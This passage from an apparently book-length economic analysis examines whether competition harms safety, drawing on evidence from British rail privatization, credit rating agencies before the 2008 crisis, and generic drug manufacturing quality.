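After the crash, Railtrack did not know how many other rails might break, so it imposed more than 1,800 emergency speed restrictions and began replacing track across the country. The disruption lasted over a year. Train operators lost an estimated 19 per cent of their revenue in that year, and one estimate put the cost to the British economy at £6 million a day.

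Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty to breaking health and safety law, and a jury convicted Network Rail, which had taken over from Railtrack. According to *Building*, the court fined Network Rail £3.5 million and Balfour Beatty £10 million, and Balfour Beatty's fine was later cut to £7.5 million in court. The final fines together were less than the estimated cost of two days' disruption. The judge dismissed the manslaughter charges against the managers.

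### Accidents before and after privatization

To find out whether Hatfield was part of a general decline, Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, analysed almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003. British Rail's accident rate had been falling for years, so he asked whether the privatized railway did as well as that trend predicted. He used a Poisson model, as Rose had for airlines:

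expected accidents in year t = a × train-kilometres in year t × exp(b × t)

Here a sets the general level and b is the yearly trend. Evans estimated both from 1967–93 data, then extended the trend to 1994–2003. The table uses figures from Evans (2013), *The economics of railway safety*. Train accidents are collisions, derailments and overruns. Personal accidents include those in which a train hits a track worker or a passenger.

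| | Fatal train accidents | Fatal personal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Trend before privatization | −5.0% a year | −3.6% a year |
| Expected, 1994–2003 | 10.8 | 319 |
| Observed, 1994–2003 | 9 | 209 |
| Difference | −1.8 | −110 |
| Standard error of the difference | 5.0 | 26 |

All four classes of accident that Evans examined were below the trend. He regards the results as strong evidence that privatization did not make safety worse, but does not claim that it improved safety.

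This is convincing for personal accidents, where the difference is more than four times its standard error. It is much less convincing for train accidents, because there were so few. The range within about two standard errors of the estimate runs from 12 fewer train accidents than expected to eight more, so these figures alone could not rule out a large increase. The method also assumes that the old trend would have continued.

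Deaths in train accidents were higher than the trend predicted because one collision, at Ladbroke Grove in 1999, killed 31 people. Evans sees no reason to blame privatization for the severity of that crash. BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007) reported his estimate that about 150 people had probably survived who would have died under the old trends. It also quoted the rail analyst Christian Wolmar as saying that privatization had contributed to crashes.

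Both could be right. Hatfield was one of nine fatal train accidents in ten years, fewer than the 11 or so that the old trend predicted. Broken or badly maintained track causes only a small share of such accidents. Across the European Union, Norway and Switzerland, Evans counted 167 fatal collisions and derailments with known causes between 1990 and 2010. Failures of track, points or other infrastructure caused 23, and trains passing red signals caused 61. Maintenance could therefore get much worse without raising the total, as long as drivers and signallers made fewer fatal mistakes.

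Track maintenance showed signs of getting worse. In May 1999, Railtrack's head of track said that insufficiently skilled work was causing more rails to break. But state ownership had not prevented such accidents either. In 1967 a broken rail derailed a British Rail train at Hither Green in London, killing 49 people. Investigators criticised the maintenance of the line, where British Rail had recently raised the speed limit.

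American railways are a useful comparison because they were already private when Congress gave them more freedom to set prices in 1980. Evans cites Savage's finding that railways in financial difficulty had neglected their track in the 1960s, which led to a sharp rise in derailments from broken rails. Safety improved after deregulation, partly because the railways had more money to invest and partly because a stronger safety regulator made sure they spent it on track and trains. The neglect in the 1960s is further evidence that financial distress can harm safety even when the state restricts price competition.

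### The decision on automatic train protection

Automatic train protection (ATP) continuously checks a train's speed and brakes if the driver is going too fast or is about to pass a red signal. In the late 1980s British Rail planned to install it across the network. Two trials showed that it worked, but by 1994 it was clear that ATP was poor value for money. Evans puts the cost at £482 million and the safety benefits over 20 years at £57 million, a benefit-cost ratio of 0.12. Of that £57 million, £25 million came from preventing deaths and injuries and the rest from avoiding damage and disruption.

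After subtracting the savings on damage and disruption, ATP would have cost about £14 million per death prevented, counting injuries as fractions of a death. The official value of preventing a death was £784,000. Evans notes that the assumed cost now looks too low, which made ATP seem better value than it was. The 8 per cent discount rate had the opposite effect, because it gave little weight to deaths prevented years later.

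The government rejected network-wide ATP in March 1995, before private companies had taken over passenger services, and asked the industry to develop a cheaper system. It decided that the extra safety cost too much, as did the American regulator that refused to require smoke detectors in cargo holds. Competition between train operators cannot explain that calculation, because British Rail had largely completed it as a state monopoly.

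Two crashes made the decision look worse. In September 1997 a passenger train passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train, killing seven people and injuring 139. *Rail Privatisation* (2015), by the public-ownership campaign group Bring Back British Rail, notes that the train was running at high speed with a defective warning system. In October 1999 a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and collided almost head-on with an express. Working ATP would have prevented both crashes, but at Southall the company could also have kept a train with faulty safety equipment out of service.

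Regulations passed in 1999 made the cheaper system, the Train Protection and Warning System, compulsory. It applies the brakes when a train approaches certain signals too fast, but does not check the train's speed continuously. The industry installed it in 2002 and 2003 at a cost of £550 million, and Evans values its safety benefits at £99 million. Private ownership did not prevent Britain from adopting a safety measure that cost more than five times its estimated benefits. Every operator had to comply, and taxpayers probably paid most of the bill through subsidies. Evans found no fatal accident between the system's installation and early 2012 that ATP would have prevented.

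### Public track, then public trains

The cost of repairs and disruption after Hatfield helped ruin Railtrack, which entered a form of bankruptcy in October 2001. Network Rail, which pays no dividends to shareholders, took over a year later. In May 2002, before the takeover, another probable maintenance failure killed seven people at Potters Bar. A train derailed when a set of points, the movable rails that direct a train onto another track, shifted beneath it. An industry inquiry could not establish a single cause but thought flawed maintenance was likely, according to Public Finance's *Inquiry finds flawed maintenance most likely cause of Potters Bar train crash* (2005).

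Network Rail then took routine track maintenance back from the contractors. Hazell reports that broken rails fell 93 per cent, from 952 in 2000 to 68 in 2021/22. Employing the maintenance workers directly may have helped, but Kemp points out that Network Rail also replaced and ground rails more intensively than British Rail or Railtrack had, which required major investment and a 200 per cent increase in subsidy.

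Some of the old failures persisted after Network Rail began employing its own maintenance staff. In February 2007 faulty points derailed a train at Grayrigg in Cumbria, killing one passenger. SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment* reports that Network Rail had missed an inspection and did not fully understand how to maintain the points. Safety then improved, and *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans 2020) reports no fatal collisions, derailments or overruns from 2008 to 2019. Private companies ran most passenger trains during those years, so good safety was compatible with private operators on publicly controlled track.

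The government has since begun to take over the trains as well. By October 2026 it owned ten of the 14 English operators that run services under contract to it, according to the Department for Transport's *Transfer of Chiltern Railways’ services into public ownership* (2026). It plans to combine track and trains under a new public body, Great British Railways. The Department for Transport's *Full steam ahead for Great British Railways as first branded train unveiled* (2026) justifies the change mainly by promising better services and simpler fares. The change would also make one organisation responsible for both the wheel and the rail, as British Rail had been.

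## Credit rating agencies before 2008

Railtrack could not judge how well its contractors had inspected the rails. Investors who lend money by buying bonds have a similar problem, because few can examine each borrower's finances. They rely on credit ratings, which are judgements of how safe a bond is. The costly safety practice in this industry is rigorous analysis, which takes staff and time and which the borrower who hires the agency may not want. Rating agencies, like classification societies in shipping, are paid by those they check. Researchers have studied what happens to ratings when competition between agencies grows.

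### Why borrowers pay for ratings

Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to D, for borrowers that have defaulted. Bonds rated BBB− or better are investment grade, and the rest are speculative, or "junk". According to an estimate in the US Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue about 98 per cent of all ratings.

Until the early 1970s, investors paid for ratings by subscription. Subscribers could share the ratings with others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011) note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that the agencies changed their business model just as cheap photocopying spread. They began to charge the issuer (the company or government that sells the bond) and publish the ratings for free. Under this issuer-pays model, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425 per cent of a bond's value in 2008, or up to $212,500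 for a $500 million bond.

Legal rules made ratings hard to do without. Banks and insurers could hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and many pension and money market funds could buy only investment-grade ones. Many of these rules required a rating from an agency recognised by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A high rating was therefore worth money to an issuer even if investors doubted it, which weakened the penalty agencies faced for inaccurate ratings.

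Issuers could also shop for ratings by asking several agencies for an opinion and publishing only the best. Shopping makes published ratings too favourable even if every agency is honest, because the highest of three honest estimates is usually too high. Shopping was difficult with ordinary corporate bonds, since Moody's and S&P rated nearly all of them, whether or not the company paid. It was easier with mortgage securities, because the agencies needed the issuer's private data to rate them. According to *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013), a bank that disliked a rating could pay a small fee to cancel the contract and keep the rating secret.

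### When a reputation is worth keeping

The agencies said that they valued their reputations more than their fees. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, built a model to work out whether competition strengthens or weakens that restraint. An honest agency in the model approves only good projects. A strategic one also approves bad projects when this is more profitable. Investors do not know which type they are dealing with, so they estimate the probability q that an agency is honest. If a project it approved fails, they lower their estimate:

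new q = λ(1 − p)q / { λ(1 − p)q + [λ(1 − p) + (1 − λ)x](1 − q) }

Here λ is the share of projects that are good, p is the chance that a good project succeeds, and x is the chance that a strategic agency approves a bad one. Bad projects always fail. Suppose λ, x and q are all one half. If good projects succeed 90 per cent of the time, one failure lowers q from 50 to 14 per cent. If they succeed only half the time, q falls to 33 per cent, because even an honest agency often approves projects that fail. Airline passengers have the same difficulty in judging an airline by one crash.

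An agency with a poor reputation gets less business, since investors will finance fewer projects based on its ratings. Competition both strengthens and weakens this penalty. It gives issuers another agency to go to, so an agency that loses its reputation loses a larger share of its business, which Camanho and colleagues call the disciplining effect. But competition also divides the market, so each agency has less future business to lose, which they call the market-sharing effect.

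Suppose that rating bonds yields total profits of $10 million a year, and that a dollar earned next year is worth 90 cents today. A monopolist's future profits are then worth $90 million. An issuer offers it $1 million to approve a bad bond, whose failure would cost the agency 2 per cent of its future business. The monopolist should refuse, because it would lose $1.8 million. An agency that shares the market equally with a rival has future profits worth only $45 million, so the same failure would cost it $0.9 million and it gains by accepting. If the rival's presence raised the loss to 3 per cent of future business, the failure would cost $1.35 million and the agency should refuse. The loss would have to double to 4 per cent to give the agency as strong an incentive to be honest as the monopolist had.

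In the full model, Camanho and colleagues found that the market-sharing effect usually outweighs the disciplining effect, so two agencies approve more bad projects than one would. The disciplining effect is strongest when the two have similar reputations. The model lets each issuer approach only one agency, and letting issuers shop for ratings would probably make competition look worse. The model also assumes that judging a project costs nothing, so it cannot show whether agencies would save money by doing less analysis. However, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment by Rabanal and Rud (2018) in which competition lowered fees and, as a result, the incentive to inflate ratings.

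### Fitch's growing share of corporate ratings

Fitch was much smaller than Moody's and S&P until it grew through mergers and new business from the late 1990s. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–06, its average share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 per cent in most kinds of transport.

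Becker and Milbourn used these differences to test how Moody's and S&P reacted, in a panel study comparing ratings in industries where Fitch grew quickly with those where it grew slowly. In the table of their main results, a "low" share for Fitch is 13 per cent and a "high" share is 31 per cent, which mark the bottom and top quarters of their data.

| Measure | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of companies | 19,630 yearly ratings | If Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, about one company in five rated one step higher |
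| Ratings of bonds | 368,811 ratings | For the same rise, about one bond in 17 rated one step higher |
| Link between ratings and the interest rates investors demanded | 110,955 bond trades | About a third weaker at a high share than at a low one |
| Default within three years, speculative compared with investment grade | 18,707 yearly observations | 7.7 times as likely at a low share, 2.2 times at a high one |

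Ratings rose slightly. They rose most for companies with heavy debts, which had the most to gain from a better rating. The loss of accuracy was more serious, because a rating is of little use if it does not separate safe companies from risky ones. But the default result uses only S&P's ratings and fewer than 200 defaults, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch's share followed growth in an industry's debt or profits, which makes it less likely that Fitch grew fastest in industries where ratings were about to rise anyway. Within an industry, Fitch also tended to rate bonds that Moody's and S&P had rated relatively low, which would make any increase in ratings look smaller.

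Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition and found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels once they controlled for unobserved features of each industry. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for features that never change, so the dispute is probably about changes over time, such as an industry becoming safer as Fitch expanded in it. Even if competition did not inflate ratings, that would not by itself explain why ratings predicted default less well, though an unobserved change in the industry might have affected that result too.

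Bae and other colleagues later studied Canada, where S&P took business from a smaller agency, DBRS. Vu and colleagues report that DBRS's ratings became more favourable and less informative. In *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards* (2019), Hung, Kraft and colleagues followed 3,714 companies in 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016 and found that ratings became stricter after Moody's and S&P gained market share. In 2007 the SEC recognised a Japanese agency, which then took business from Moody's and S&P. The two agencies' ratings of Japanese companies became more generous relative to their ratings of other companies in the region.

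Stricter ratings are not always more accurate. Hung and colleagues found no increase in defaults over those years that would justify the lower ratings, so a dominant agency may have protected its reputation by being too harsh. Companies with unexpectedly low ratings went on to borrow less. The international evidence therefore gives more support to the claim that competition makes ratings more generous than to the claim that it makes them worse.

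### Mortgage securities

In the years before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in slices. The top slice was paid first, so it could deserve an AAA rating even if many of the loans were risky. Banks also bundled some of these slices into new securities, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which they also sliced. A bank could earn more if an agency would rate a larger slice AAA.

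*Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, found that Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the three main rating agencies' combined revenue more than doubled between 2002 and 2007, to over $6 billion a year, mostly because of complex securities. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed CDO ratings at Moody's, told the Commission that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker on that deal took it to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

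Griffin and colleagues tried to separate shopping from catering, in which agencies lower their standards to keep clients. If banks had only shopped, securities rated by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than those rated by one. But among 2,790 CDOs, AAA slices with both ratings defaulted more often, although investors had accepted lower interest on them because they trusted two ratings more than one. In *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Benmelech and Dlugosz had found that securities with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if banks shopped. Their data covered a wider range of securities but ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

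Griffin and colleagues also obtained the assumptions that each agency had fed into its model for 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of the probability of default differed by 30 per cent on average, yet the agencies usually approved AAA slices of the same size. When Moody's assumptions justified 10 per cent more AAA than S&P's, S&P approved about 7 per cent more than its own model supported. In the reverse case, Moody's approved about 3.5 per cent more than its model supported. CDOs with larger upward adjustments later had more downgrades, which suggests that the agencies were matching each other to win business, rather than adjusting for good reasons that their models left out.

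The agencies were also short of time and staff. The SEC's *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff’s Examinations* (2008) covers all three agencies. According to Corporate Law and Governance's *USA credit rating agencies SEC report* (2008), none had comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs. Risk.net's *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* adds that two agencies had not hired staff as fast as their CDO business grew, and that two had issued some ratings before settling problems their analysts had raised.

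*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* recounts that, starting in July 2007, Moody's and S&P cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these mortgage securities and CDOs to junk. A downgrade is a forecast of losses, and some of the securities still paid in full. Even so, AAA had meant something quite different for these securities than for companies. In Becker and Milbourn's corporate data, no company rated AA− or higher defaulted within three years.

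Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* notes that the Commission's majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", and that four members dissented. S&P replied that its downgrades reflected an unprecedented housing slump that many others had also failed to foresee, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. Benmelech and Dlugosz likewise blame statistical models that did not allow for defaults across the whole economy at once. That mistake could explain why both agencies were too optimistic, but not why each adjusted its ratings towards those of whichever agency was more lenient.

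### When a new rater raised standards

Competition has sometimes improved ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite a study which found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P entered the market, where A.M. Best had previously had no serious rival.

The evidence on ratings of governments is mixed. Vu and colleagues studied 132 countries from 2000 to 2016. When Fitch's share in a region rose by one standard deviation, ratings there were on average 1.6 steps higher from Moody's and one step higher from S&P. The increase was clearer for governments that paid for their ratings. When DBRS gained share, however, the larger agencies became stricter. DBRS's own ratings were slightly more generous than theirs, and Vu and colleagues think the larger agencies wanted to make the newcomer look unreliable. DBRS alone rated Portugal investment grade, which kept Portuguese bonds eligible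 as collateral at the European Central Bank.

Egan-Jones, a small American agency, charges investors instead of issuers. According to Griffin and colleagues, Xia found that competition from Egan-Jones improved S&P's corporate ratings, especially for companies that outsiders found hard to judge. An agency that investors pay gains nothing by inflating issuers' ratings, and investors can compare its ratings with S&P's.

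The agencies' history offers a more direct test. S&P kept charging investors until 1974, a few years after Moody's began charging issuers. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to the same level once issuers paid, although the number of large agencies had not changed.

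Research cited by Becker and Milbourn found that competition improved the work of stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts. But investors can check a forecast of next quarter's profits within months, while a bond may not mature for 20 years, so faster feedback may partly explain why competition affected analysts and rating agencies differently.

Who pays for ratings therefore seems to matter more than the number of raters, but changing the payer would not remove every reason for leniency. A fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds can benefit from a generous rating, and investors who already own a bond do not want it downgraded. It also matters whether the issuer can drop a strict agency. Companies could not stop Moody's and S&P from rating their bonds, and even the larger estimates of Fitch's effect on corporate ratings are well below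 one step. Banks could drop an agency from a mortgage deal, and those ratings failed on a much larger scale. Mortgage securities were also harder to assess, so the banks' freedom to choose does not fully explain the failures.

### Reform and the market since

In 2006, Congress gave the SEC power to register and oversee rating agencies and made it easier for new ones to win recognition. But the law barred the SEC from regulating the substance of the agencies' rating methods. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, which reduced the legal value of a high rating. It also required the SEC to examine rating agencies regularly and publish reports on the examinations.

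Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Dodd-Frank did little to change the conflict of interest in the issuer-pays model. Congress had considered having a public board assign agencies to complex securities, so that banks could no longer choose their own. Congress instead asked the SEC to study the idea. The SEC published its report in December 2012 but did not introduce such a system.

The European Union chose to encourage competition. Issuers that want more than one rating must consider an agency with no more than 10 per cent of the market, and record their decision if they do not appoint one. Smaller agencies can also obtain data on complex securities and rate them without being asked by the issuer. This measure is more promising than the first, because an agency that the issuer did not hire has less reason to please it. Vu and colleagues found that the link between competition and generous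 sovereign ratings weakened after the American and European reforms, particularly at Moody's and S&P.

New agencies have taken little of the market. The number of agencies that the SEC recognises rose from three to nine by January 2020, but Moody's, S&P and Fitch still accounted for 98.8 per cent of outstanding ratings of government securities. By January 2021 S&P's maximum standard fee for rating a corporate bond was 0.072 per cent of the bond's value, about 70 per cent higher than in 2008.

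## Generic drugs and manufacturing quality

Generic drugs are copies of branded drugs whose main patents have expired. *In Defense of the Middleman*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Pennsylvania (Ishitani, 2025), reports that generics make up 91 per cent of American prescriptions and cost 80 to 85 per cent less than the branded versions. Patients have difficulty judging the quality of these drugs. A patient whose blood pressure stays high rarely learns whether the tablets were to blame, because the illness or a few missed doses could also explain it.

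### Why the cheapest version wins

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets companies sell generic drugs in the United States without repeating the original clinical trials. A company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its copy has the same active ingredient in the same amount, that the body absorbs it in the same way, and that its factory can make the drug consistently.

After approval, quality depends on how the company runs the factory. Ball (2025), a professor of operations management at Indiana University, told a Senate committee that two firms can make identically designed drugs in completely different ways. One may have well-trained staff and good equipment, while the other has poorly trained staff and machines that are out of calibration.

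The law treats both products as interchangeable, so a pharmacist can replace one with the other without a new prescription. Wosińska (2025), an economist at the Brookings Institution, told the same committee that insurers usually pay a pharmacy the same amount whichever version it buys. The pharmacy keeps the difference between that payment and its purchase price, so it wants the cheapest version. Four buying groups purchase more than 90 per cent of the generics sold through American pharmacies. Their contracts often require a manufacturer to match any lower price from a rival, sometimes every week.

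Generic prices fall quickly as rivals enter. *Protecting Seniors’ Access to Essential Medications*, a staff report from the Senate Special Committee on Aging, cites a government analysis which found that prices drop by about 20 per cent when a generic has three makers and by 70 to 80 per cent when it has ten or more. Many of the best-selling generics now cost a pharmacy less than $1.50 for a month's supply.

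At these prices, manufacturers look for savings everywhere. Wosińska describes production lines that make 20 to 30 products a year, where a careless changeover can leave traces of one drug in the next. Firms may also employ fewer quality staff, or give them less independence from the managers responsible for output. Outsiders can't easily tell which drugs are affected, because the FDA treats the location of a drug's factory as a trade secret and its public inspection reports do not name the drugs. Generic makers have very thin profit margins, and in Kranton's model a firm needs a margin to make honesty worthwhile.

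### More rivals and more serious recalls

Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018), in *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, tested whether competition is associated with worse manufacturing. They measured competition using the FDA's list of approved drugs and compared it with recalls over 12 years. Their data covered 939 recalls at 64 firms, according to Roddel (2018), in *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry*. Their test is more direct than those in most of the airline studies, which looked at profits instead of competition.

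Greater competition was associated with more recalls for serious faults, meaning those that could kill a patient or cause treatable harm, and with fewer recalls for minor faults, such as small labelling errors. If competition only made manufacturing worse, recalls for minor faults should have become more common too.

Ball and his co-authors attribute the difference to how much choice managers have. A firm can hardly avoid recalling a drug that might kill someone, but it can use its judgement about whether to recall one over a small fault. In the interview *Pressure To Produce Cheaper Generics Linked to More Hazardous Drug Recalls*, they suggest that firms under competitive pressure may skip these minor recalls to avoid the consequences. This is plausible but remains an inference, because nobody has counted the faults that firms kept quiet about.

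Ishitani's data show a similar pattern. Before their first recall, recalled drugs had a median price of 41 cents a unit, compared with 76 cents for drugs that were never recalled, and they faced slightly more competitors. But they also had nearly four times as many prescriptions. A firm that makes more batches has more chances to get one wrong, so these figures cannot separate the effect of competition from that of volume.

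### Where a drug is made

Recalls depend partly on firms' own decisions, so *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (2025), by Noh, Gray, Ball and colleagues, looks at harm to patients instead. To find out where each drug was made, the researchers extracted factory identification numbers from a large database of drug labels, according to Ball. They linked each factory's drugs to reports of serious adverse events, such as hospitalisation, disability or death. They compared only drugs that had the same active ingredient, came in the same form (such as a tablet) and were taken the same way.

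The sample contained 1,284 drugs from emerging economies, 93 per cent of them from India, and 1,159 equivalents from advanced economies, mostly the United States. According to *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*, the drugs from emerging economies had 54 per cent more unexpected serious adverse events. Drugs that had been generic for several years accounted for the entire difference. This links the result to competition, because prices fall as a generic ages, which gives makers more reason to cut costs. Gray says in IBJ's *Study co-authored by IU researcher* that there are good manufacturers in India and bad ones in the United States.

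The Indian industry rejected the study, objecting that a link between a drug and an adverse event does not prove that the drug caused it (ThePrint, *Top pharma alliance refutes ‘ill-researched’ US study*). Ball replies that random errors in the reports could not have produced such a strong difference between equivalent drugs. This does not rule out systematic errors. If Indian-made versions reach more patients, or sicker ones, they will attract more reports even if their quality is just as good. The result therefore depends on how well the study allowed for such differences.

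Tests of the drugs themselves have had less worrying results. *Quality Testing of Difficult-to-Make Prescription Pharmaceutical Products Marketed in the US* covers samples of hard-to-make drugs that the FDA bought and tested. American factories made some of the generics about as consistently as Indian and other Asian factories did, or slightly less consistently. The region where a drug was made did not reliably indicate its quality. However, the samples did not represent the whole American market, and the tests could not show whether a factory would maintain its standards in other years.

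Foreign factories have also had an advantage in inspections. The FDA usually inspects American plants with little or no warning, but it has traditionally given plants in India and China weeks or months of notice, partly because inspectors need visas. In a working paper on a recent trial of unannounced inspections in India, Ball and his colleagues compared the same plants before and during the trial and found that the odds of the worst grade rose by nearly 250 per cent. At that rate, a plant with a 10 per cent chance of the worst grade with notice would have about a 28 per cent chance without it. Some plants may have got worse in the meantime, but the increase is large enough to suggest that many were tidying up before inspectors arrived.

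Ball is an author of the recall study, the adverse-event study and the inspection paper, so their results do not come from independent research groups. Ishitani's work is a useful check on them.

### How common are failures?

Ishitani used freedom of information requests to obtain the FDA's inspection results and enforcement actions for 2000–2022, then added recall announcements. Over those years about 57 per cent of factories failed an inspection, and firms recalled 12 per cent of drugs at least once because of a risk to patients.

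The first figure sounds worse than it is, because Ishitani counts a factory as failing if inspectors found either "objectionable" conditions, which the FDA grades "voluntary action indicated", or "unacceptable" ones. Only 28 per cent of factories received the worse grade. American factories did no better than foreign ones, failing 70 per cent of their inspections compared with 68 per cent for the average country. This comparison probably makes foreign factories look better than they were, because they often knew that inspectors were coming.

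The share of drugs recalled each year rose from 0.9 per cent to 3.0 per cent over the period. Stricter inspection may explain part of this rise. After contaminated supplies of the blood thinner heparin from China killed about 100 people in 2007 and 2008, the FDA increased its oversight of foreign factories under a new commissioner, Margaret Hamburg. In her second year, the number of warning letters rose by 156 per cent. Factories can hardly have deteriorated that much in a year, so the FDA was evidently inspecting more closely or tolerating less.

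Some drugs seem to be persistently worse made than others. For up to ten years after a recall, a recalled drug was about three times as likely as the average drug to have another quality problem. But inspectors pay more attention to factories with bad records, which would exaggerate the difference.

Ishitani notes that medical studies have largely found generics about as effective as the branded originals. But those studies do not compare different makers of the same generic, so a few bad producers may not show up in the average result.

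### What buyers do with bad news

The large buying groups might judge a factory's quality for patients, who can't do it themselves. Ishitani tested this in a difference-in-differences study using prescription data from a large health insurer. She compared drugs after a recall with drugs whose first recall came later. Purchases of a recalled drug fell by an average of 60 per cent, and its market share stayed low for up to ten years, long after most recalls were over.

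Failed inspections had hardly any effect on market share. After an inspection, drugs from factories that passed gained 2.1 percentage points of market share, and drugs from factories that failed gained 2.0. Even the worst grade made no measurable difference. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss of sales, but they do rule out a loss as large as the one after a recall.

Ishitani's explanation is that a recall costs the buyer money and a failed inspection does not. After a recall, pharmacies have to remove the faulty batches and may run out of stock, and the drug is more likely to disappear from the market later. Buyers' manuals describe scoring suppliers on recalls and reliable delivery but do not otherwise mention quality. A simpler explanation is that buyers did not connect the failed inspections with particular drugs, since the public reports do not name them. Ishitani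 considers this unlikely because the industry press covers many of the failures and the buying groups have dealt with the same makers for decades.

Publishing information about quality may achieve little unless the people who choose the product also suffer when it is bad. Published crash tests had an advantage because people choosing a car expect to ride in it. The buying groups that choose generic drugs do not take them, and they have no legal duty to put patients' interests first.

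Generic drugs compete mainly on price, but buyers also give some weight to the risk of a recall. Ishitani estimated from the prices buyers accepted that they would pay 2 per cent more for each 10 per cent reduction in the probability of a future recall. In her model, this preference increases the share of drugs without a recall by 27 per cent compared with a market in which buyers consider only price.

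Recalls can also hurt patients by reducing supply. In markets with ten or fewer makers, a recall raised the probability of a national shortage by 41 per cent. Across all markets, the share of patients who did not take their medicine as prescribed rose by 4 to 5 per cent.

### Intas and the cisplatin shortage

In 2023 the FDA banned imports from two factories owned by the Indian company Intas. Ishitani recounts that inspectors had found a "cascade of failure" in quality control and that staff had deliberately destroyed testing records, including by pouring acid on them. Without those records, nobody could check whether a batch had passed its tests. The inspection did not establish that staff did this because of low prices.

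Intas made about half of the United States' supply of cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug for several kinds of cancer. Other makers could not replace the lost supply. Hospitals rationed chemotherapy drugs, which delayed care for up to 8 per cent of cancer patients in 2023 and 2024. To replace the output of a factory it no longer trusted, the FDA then let a Chinese company, Qilu, sell cisplatin in the United States that had not gone through the agency's normal approval checks.

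About 40 per cent of the manufacturers in Ishitani's data had recalls or failed inspections at least as often as Intas. If the FDA closed every factory with a similar record, it would cause many more shortages.

Regulators have punished some companies severely. Ranbaxy, another Indian company, pleaded guilty to seven felonies in 2013 and agreed to pay $500 million. It had made false statements to the FDA, kept incomplete testing records and not reported on time that some batches had failed their tests. A penalty of that size may deter other firms, but only if they expect the FDA to act against them too.

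*When cheap becomes fragile* (Brookings, 2026), an updated version of Wosińska's testimony, describes some makers as "too important to fail". If a company supplies much of an essential drug, the FDA may relax its rules to avoid a shortage. She compares the agency to a traffic officer who gives warnings instead of fines. The Senate staff report cites a ProPublica investigation that identified more than 150 generics the FDA had exempted from import bans, almost all from Indian factories. Janet Woodcock, a former senior FDA official, said the agency had not actively searched its adverse event reports for patterns of harm from the exempted drugs.

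The FDA's fear of shortages is reasonable. A record number of shortages followed Hamburg's stricter enforcement, and a House committee complained in 2012 that FDA action had in effect closed 30 per cent of manufacturing capacity. But leniency does not guarantee supply, since manufacturing problems caused 46 per cent of shortages in 2022 and more than half in earlier counts.

Price competition contributes to the FDA's difficulty. Makers of injectable drugs can reduce costs by producing on a very large scale, and few firms can afford to enter the market. According to Wosińska, single factories have supplied 60 per cent of one-litre saline bags and half of the chemotherapy drug carboplatin. A market can therefore go from having so many rivals that margins are poor to having so few that the FDA cannot close a bad factory.

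### Proposals for reform

Ball wants every drug label to show where the drug was made and a quality rating of up to five stars. In experiments with thousands of participants, he and his colleagues found that consumers and pharmacists preferred a five-star drug from India or China to a three-star drug from the United States. People would evidently use the ratings if they could choose between versions of a drug.

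Patients usually can't choose a higher-rated version of a drug at the pharmacy counter. Wosińska notes that a pharmacy earns nothing extra by stocking a better version, so a patient who dislikes a drug's quality rating may have to accept it or go without. She thinks ratings could do harm unless insurers first change how they pay pharmacies. Ishitani found that buyers who do have a choice barely reacted to failed inspections, which supports her view.

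Another approach is to pay for reliability. In May 2024 the Senate Finance Committee proposed extra payments to hospitals and doctors under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, if they signed contracts of at least three years with reliable makers of generic injectables. This would give the makers steadier sales and give hospitals a reason to consider more than price. Ishitani simulated a subsidy for reliable drugs in the pharmacy market and found that it would increase the share of high-quality drugs by 24 per cent and prices by 29 per cent. The least reliable makers would probably leave the market, which would improve average quality at first but reduce the number of suppliers in the long run.

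Wosińska also recommends the European Union's system, in which each importer must appoint a "qualified person" who certifies every batch and is personally liable for that decision. A laboratory in the EU must also retest each batch, unless the EU and the exporting country have agreed to recognise each other's inspections. Because the importer appoints the qualified person, that person is a paid checker, like a classification society in shipping. But personal liability gives the qualified person a strong reason to refuse a doubtful batch, and retesting makes it harder for a factory to hide poor quality with false records.

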